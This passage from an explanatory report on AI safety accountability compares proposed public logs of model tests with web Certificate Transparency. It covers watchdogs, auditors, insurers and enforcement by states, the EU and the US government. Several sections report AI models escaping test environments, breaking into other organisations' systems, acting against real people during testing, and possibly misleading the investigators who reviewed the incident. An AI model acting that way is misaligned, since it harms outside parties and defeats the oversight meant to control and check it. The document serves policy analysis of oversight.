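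| Customers | Which model they received, and when | To protect their own business | The customers |
| Insurers | Past claims and losses | To set a price for the risk | Policyholders |
| Government institutes | The tests they ran themselves | Public duty | Taxpayers |

### Advocacy groups and archives

The Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, has a dashboard called Watchtower. It uses published documents to track changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

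In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model whose rate was 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

A case at Google was harder to establish. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The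 Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had run on the new model from the start. A log that identified each model by the same label in every entry could have shown on the first day which model Deep Think was using.

In both cases the group noticed a problem because a company had published a surprising score, and it had no way of seeing unpublished scores.

In February 2025, The Midas Project also reported that most of the sixteen companies that had made safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit had not fully kept them, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

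This work can create legal and insurance problems for a small nonprofit. Futurism reports that OpenAI, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, subpoenaed the Midas Project. An OpenAI executive suggested that the group had suddenly appeared around the time Musk sued. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that it had never taken money from Musk. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the dispute.

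Software can do the most tedious part of watching a log. In one of its collections, Open Terms Archive checks 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day and records changes. A similar program could save an AI safety log's tree heads, request consistency proofs and report overdue entries. An advocacy group could run the program cheaply without understanding the tests, though the program would not find the unlogged test C.

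### Two attempts to score the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the promises.

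The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six areas, chose their own weights and gave written reasons. The institute published the averages but kept each reviewer's grades confidential.

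| | White House study, 2025 | Safety index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 9 |
| Evidence | The companies' own public documents, to the end of 2024 | Public material and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 (C+) |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |
| Other results | Average 53% | OpenAI and Google DeepMind both C; xAI and DeepSeek both F |

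A low score can mean that a company did little or that it published little, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero for protecting their models' weights from theft, but a company may have good security and reason not to describe it. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

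The index has a similar weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey and took the top five places. Answering gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey was itself one of the 37 indicators, though companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer.

A log with a fixed place for each promised step would save scorers from searching hundreds of documents, but they still couldn't tell whether the recorded results were right. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The centre found similar practices in system cards from OpenAI and Google.

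### Employees, rivals, customers and insurers

Employees know far more. Someone who ran test C would notice that it was missing from the log. Employees would also know about pressures that test results don't show. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

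But employees depend on the developer for their pay, and reporting the developer may end their careers. The index's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. A public log would at least make an employee's report easier to check. The employee could say that a particular test was missing for a particular week, and an investigator would know which records to request.

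Rival developers have the expertise to notice that a competitor's test plan is unusually thin and a commercial reason to point it out. Certificate authorities have examined one another's certificates in this way. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that researchers at AI companies already read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how others handle practical problems, though these documents often lack the details they need. But rivals, like other outsiders, don't know which tests a competitor ran.

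They may also prefer to cooperate. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could see results that outsiders can't, but its members might go easy on one another because each would have its own models tested in turn.

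A customer such as a bank has good reason to want a safe model, and it knows when it received each version and under what name. It could check that the log contained an approval for each version, but it couldn't tell whether any tests had been omitted, because customers see only a model's answers.

An insurer that covered a developer's losses would have the strongest financial motive of any outsider to watch the log, since a hidden danger could cost it a lot. It could also refuse cover unless the developer showed it the full records. However, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that a market for insuring frontier AI is difficult to build because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks. They wrote in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would license independent organisations to make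 such assessments. If they are right, insurers could not start watching the log until somebody else was already doing so.

### How outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the companies for reporting this but argued that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

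That is slightly too strong, because the organisations affected could sometimes discover it. Hugging Face's security staff noticed suspicious activity on their own systems, and OpenAI says it noticed too. The Anthropic cases fit Holz's description better. Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three companies' systems only months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records. Freedman and Hadfield point out that no independent institution would have uncovered the incidents if Anthropic had kept quiet.

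Public officials initially knew little more than the press had reported. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and their letter cites press reports for the facts (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the group believed OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. An official with subpoena power could use even a log of hashes as a list of records to demand.

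### The terms of an outside review

The two research groups that spent six days at OpenAI that summer saw much more than the attorneys general had, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much they depended on the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, and the groups and the company agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the models had done, or whether the company's remedies were adequate.

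OpenAI also selected the records. It first supplied about 285 transcripts of AI agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

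METR tested whether the larger collection was complete by using a separate record of messages that the agents had sent one another. It picked 100 of these messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. METR estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's search had not missed much, although OpenAI had supplied both records.

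The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it. Anyone studying the records behind a large AI safety log would face a similar problem.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR reported that, except where the text said so, nothing important to the conclusions had been removed. METR also acknowledged that a report like this might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, a site owner can complain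 about a certificate without risking its access to the log.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, help validate its main findings.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Permanent access could reduce this dependence. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding for being unfavourable.

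In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who work and drink with a company's staff find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thought that giving an auditor a million documents was as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. An auditor could use a log to decide which conversations to have, though it would not replace them. If the log showed that a developer had repeated a test four times in two days, the auditor could ask the person who ran it why.

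More auditors are coming. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

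Cotra, who took part in the METR investigation, doubts that checking companies' claims is the most urgent task, because most of the claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge the evaluators too. This is a good argument against a log that contains only general assurances, but a weaker one against a log that contains test settings, scores and dates.

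### Outsiders with matching records

An outside evaluator that has tested a model knows that the log should contain an entry for that test. It knows the date, the version it received and the result, so it can tell if the entry is false or missing. For that entry, it is in nearly the same position as a site owner checking a certificate log.

Some of these records already exist. SecureBio published the dates on which it received GPT-6.2 Astra and reported its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute has records of its own tests, and Anthropic included one of the institute's results in the system card for Mythos 5. According to Simula, the institute found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The institute would have known if Anthropic had left the result out.

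The institute has also found and published a problem without waiting for a developer. On 28 July 2026 it detected unusual data transfers from its own systems during a cybersecurity test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It was able to disclose them in its own *Incident Report* because it ran the tests and kept the records.

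Other outsiders have narrower records. Companies that get early access to a model know when it arrived, which is the date disputed in one reading of the Mythos case. An organisation that a model has attacked knows when the attack happened, so it could check the developer's entry about the incident.

An evaluator could check its entry even if the log hid the score behind a salted hash. Suppose the evaluator scored a model at 35% and chose the salt 20. With the toy hash from the previous section, 7 × 35 + 9 × 20 = 425, so the entry should contain 25. If the developer had recorded 22% with the same salt, the entry would contain 34, and the evaluator would see the difference.

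The evaluator would also need a way to convince others that an entry was missing. When the evaluator delivered its results, the developer could sign a receipt that contained a hash of the results and promised a log entry by a fixed date. If the date passed without an entry, the evaluator could publish the receipt as evidence of a broken promise, as with the web's signed certificate timestamps (SCTs). The evaluator's contract would have to allow this, because a confidentiality agreement that let the developer veto publication could make the receipt useless.

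### Why matching records reach only part of the log

A developer knows which tests outsiders have records of, so it could log all of those faithfully and still omit an embarrassing test of its own. If outsiders ran 4 of a model's 40 tests and found all 4 in the log, they would learn almost nothing about the other 36.

An auditor could check whether the log is complete by picking 100 test runs from the developer's computing records, at random so that the developer can't predict the choice, and looking for each one in the log. If 3% of the runs were missing, the chance of picking 100 that were all present would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who found all 100 could therefore be fairly confident that the developer had logged at least 97% of its runs. But if the developer had hidden a single run out of 10,000, the auditor would have only a 1% chance of picking it.

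The method also assumes that the computing records are complete. A developer that controls its own computers could delete a run from both those records and the log. If a developer rents computers from a cloud company, the cloud company has its own record of how much computing the developer used, but not necessarily what it was for.

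## Who could refuse an unlogged model or punish its developer

A website certificate works only if browsers accept it, so browser makers can enforce logging by rejecting unlogged certificates. Nobody can reject a hidden evaluation run, because the developer learns the result whether or not anyone else sees it. The developer can also use its own model without outside approval. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

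To enforce logging, someone would have to withhold something the developer needs, such as customers' money, computing power, insurance or legal permission to sell the model.

The browser's check is also automatic. Most of those who could penalize an AI developer would first have to discover a breach and then decide to act, so a developer might gamble that nobody will notice. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $100 million by hiding a bad result and releasing a model early, and the penalty if it is caught is $600 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is only $60 million, and a developer that cares only about money hides the result. The chance would have to exceed about 17% for disclosure to be more profitable. A CA that leaves a certificate out of the logs can't count on going unnoticed, because the certificate fails the first time somebody opens the site in Chrome.

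### Why browser makers could govern the issuers

Browser makers enforced Certificate Transparency though no law required it. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain how this was possible in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, using ten interviews and almost a decade of records from the CA/Browser Forum. Browser makers profit from web traffic, so they lose money if people stop trusting websites, and one careless certificate authority (CA) endangers every site. A browser maker that acted alone might lose users to a laxer browser, but a small group can agree to act together, and the platforms of Apple, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 90% of browser use.

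CAs have little to sell if browsers reject their certificates. Browser makers also had little income at stake when they punished a CA, since one estimate put the commercial CA market at $160 million in 2023.

Browser makers could impose a rule on CAs even after the CAs had voted it down. In September 2019, browser makers and CAs voted on Google's proposal to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that took part voted in favour, but only 35% of the CAs did, and the proposal failed. Apple then announced that it would enforce the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed.

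Governments once expected to run such systems themselves. In March 1995 Utah passed a law that put a state agency at the top of a hierarchy of CAs, and Malaysia and several American states passed laws modelled on it. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) describes how private companies and engineers built the web's system instead. Grindal and colleagues think governments were badly placed to do it, because the web crosses borders and the rules require detailed technical knowledge. Governments also spy on web traffic. Kazakhstan, for example, made people install a root certificate that it could use to read their private communications.

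Google runs its own CA, which Grindal and colleagues name as one of Cloudflare's suppliers. Google could therefore gain customers when Chrome distrusts a rival, and it probably benefited from an exemption in the Symantec case. Grindal and colleagues are thus too generous to browser makers when they write that these companies do not take part in the market for certificates. Website owners and users have no vote in the Forum and depend on the CAs and browser makers to represent them.

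Browser makers were exposed to the harm from bad certificates and were financially independent of the certificate authorities they punished. No candidate for enforcing an AI safety log meets both conditions.

### Customers and cloud platforms

The 2024 proposal for a national model registry relies mainly on customers to enforce registration. McKernon and colleagues would require businesses to check that any frontier model they use is registered, and would fine those that don't. They compare this to the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities and American pharmacies check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. The duty would fall mainly on companies such as phone makers and search engines, since prosecuting members of the public for using an unregistered chatbot would waste the government's time. It could take effect 6 to 12 months after the registry opened, to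 give businesses time to learn the rules.

Large customers would then probably demand contracts that guarantee registration. This would give developers a commercial reason to comply, and officials would not have to police each one directly.

A similar law could forbid businesses to use a model without a logged approval. In the invented log with nine entries, the developer approved model A4 but released B9. A cloud platform that received the model's files could compute their hash, see that it didn't match the approval, and refuse to offer B9. A customer who uses a model through the developer's own servers never receives the files, so they would need evidence from the server's hardware, like the evidence iPhones require from Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

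The check would stop a developer from releasing a model it hadn't approved. But the platform would still accept A4 if the developer had left an alarming test of it out of the log.

Cloud companies could also require logging in their contracts and stop supplying computing power to developers that break the rule. Developers need computing power even for models they never release, so cloud companies would have some influence over internal use, which ordinary customers don't have. This would not work on a developer with its own data centres, such as Google.

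But cloud companies have strong reasons to be lenient. They sell computing power to developers and earn money from offering the developers' models to their own customers. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A cloud company that suspended a developer it partly owned would lose sales and reduce the value of its investment. It might be more willing to suspend a rival. Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so it could be too lenient to protect its investment or too harsh to weaken a competitor.

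### Public buyers and insurers

A government could require logging in its purchasing contracts, as Brundage and colleagues suggested for audits. Private customers could still use an unlogged model that the government refused to buy, so the requirement would matter most to developers that depend heavily on government sales.

Public buyers also want good software at a low price. According to a headline carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the California governor's office promoted a partnership with Anthropic that gives state agencies and local governments a 50% discount on Claude. An agency that refused an unlogged version would lose the discount and need a replacement. Its managers would face both problems immediately, while other people would get most of the benefit of better safety records.

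An insurer could refuse to cover a developer without a complete log, but the developer might go without insurance. The refusal would matter more if a law, a lender or a large customer required cover. Insurers would also need a trusted way to assess catastrophic risks, which they lack, according to Freedman and Hadfield.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than any customer. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that the state was formally investigating the Hugging Face incident by September 2026 and that Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. He sued in mid-November.

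The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It says OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state still has to prove these allegations.

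Because no public log listed these incidents, the state had to rely on OpenAI to say how many there were.

The complaint's first page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face attack met that definition. Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials may need a report before they can tell whether an incident meets these conditions.

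The state wants civil penalties and an injunction. As passed in 2025, SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer. An injunction could have more effect, for example by requiring OpenAI to record every future loss of control and give the record to the state. However, the state sued about four months after the attack, and a trial could take much longer.

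### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales. For a company with sales of $20 billion, that is $600 million, the penalty in the earlier example. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

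The Commission has not yet used the power to withdraw a model. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. Its AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

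The case may show whether the Commission can punish a developer for what happens during testing. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing when they broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some legal experts doubted that the Act covers that. If those experts are right, a developer might also be able to leave some early internal tests out of a log without breaking the Act.

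The Commission has an advantage over a single cloud company, because a developer can't escape an EU-wide restriction by moving to another platform. But the developer could still sell the model and use it internally outside Europe.

### How the US government took two models offline

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, which are laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives most of the sequence:

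- **12 June:** The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to the models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.
- **26 June:** The department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, but not those on Fable 5.
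- **30 June:** The department withdrew the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored access.

The order applied even to Anthropic's internal use of the models, although a developer normally needs nobody's permission to use a model internally. It could have disrupted any team that included foreign nationals, though it did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models.

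The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after an American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem and said the government had lost trust in the company. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards.

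The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

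Outsiders had little evidence to judge the decision by. The government had not published the order when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No other agencies had formally reviewed the order, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no such review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). Browser makers also have the final say on which certificate authorities to trust, but Google and Mozilla published their evidence against WoSign and Symantec and let the companies reply in public.

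The order shows that a government can remove a leading model within hours. It is weaker evidence that a government would do so over a missing log entry, because officials were reacting to a security flaw they thought foreign intelligence services might exploit.

### The White House Accord

The US government has since relied more on agreements. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) of 29 September is a set of voluntary commitments. To carry out part of it, six AI companies have pledged to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

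Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, calls the accord self-regulatory. Others could still act on an auditor's report. If banks bought only models with a clean audit report, for instance, a developer could lose sales when an auditor withheld one. The standards could require auditors to compare the log with the developer's computing records before signing the report.

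The government also has a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release, but in August Axios reported that it would keep the programme's rules secret. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, accepted that some details could help attackers but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It argued that the secrecy prevents the public from knowing whether officials approved a model on its merits or because of the company's political connections. People could have the same doubts when officials block a model. A log that recorded the government's decisions as well as the developer's would at least show whether the government treated similar cases alike.

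### Penalties in stages

Browser makers rarely removed a CA all at once. They could require extra logging, reject only new certificates, or phase out the old ones. AI developers could face similar stages:

| Stage | Example from the web | Equivalent for an AI developer | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Symantec had to log every certificate from June 2016 | Log every test, including early and internal ones, and let an auditor compare them with computing records | Courts, regulators, large customers |
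| Cut-off for new models | Chrome rejects Entrust certificates first logged after 11 November 2024 | Customers keep the models they have but accept no new ones | Cloud platforms, public buyers, regulators |
| Full removal | Mozilla removed DigiNotar; Chrome phased out Symantec's old certificates | The developer withdraws all its models, at once or by set dates | Governments |

Requiring an AI developer to log more would harm customers less than other penalties would, and it would give investigators more evidence if the developer broke the rules again. Google could enforce this requirement on Symantec because Chrome rejected certificates that Symantec didn't log, but an auditor would have to look for tests missing from an AI developer's log.

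A cut-off for new models would depend on when the log added each release. Suppose the cut-off is 31 March. Model A4 enters the log on 16 March, so customers may keep using it. Model C2 enters on 20 April, so cloud platforms refuse it. The developer can't backdate C2's entry, and it can't pass C2 off as A4 because the hashes differ. A developer might rush an unfinished model into the log on 30 March, so the rule would also have to require completed tests and an approval.

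This would put growing pressure on the developer as its old models fell further behind its competitors' models. It would also target the newest models, which are usually the most capable and may pose the greatest risks.

However, a cut-off could block safety fixes. If the developer repaired a flaw in A4's filters, the new version would have a different hash, and platforms would reject it. The rule would need an exception for repairs, and an expert would have to decide whether a change presented as a repair was actually a new model. Entrust's customers did not have this problem, because their existing certificates kept working without updates.

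Full removal would cost much more. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $20 billion and earns half of that from one model. If it withdrew the model for 19 days, the time between the June order and the return of Anthropic's models, it would lose up to about $520 million. That is close to the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size, although the loss would be smaller if customers switched to the developer's older models. Customers would also suffer, and in June they had no time to prepare, whereas Symantec's customers had months.

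Even after a model is removed, its developer still has the weights and can use them unless an order forbids it. If the developer has already published the weights, nobody can reliably recall the copies other people have.

### Few developers and costly substitutes

A website owner who loses one CA can get an equivalent certificate from another, often for free. In a sample of 487,476 web addresses from January 2023, Grindal and colleagues found that 61% of the certificates came from Let's Encrypt, a free CA. But only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and the models are not interchangeable. A business that changes developers may have to rewrite its prompts, reconnect its software and repeat its tests.

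A business that refused the best available model would also fall behind competitors that kept using it. Mozilla faced a similar problem when it considered acting against Symantec before Chrome did. A law that applied to every business would remove this problem within one country, but companies abroad could still use the model.

Strict rules could reduce the number of developers further. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, said the costs of such requirements could protect established developers from smaller competitors, but added that the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large companies could absorb the cost of regulation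 but young ones often could not.

Logging would probably cost far less than the monitoring OpenAI proposed, because a developer already keeps records of its tests and would only have to publish hashes of them. Even the basic audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would burden developers more than logging. A law could exempt small companies, as SB 53 exempts them from publishing a safety framework, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.
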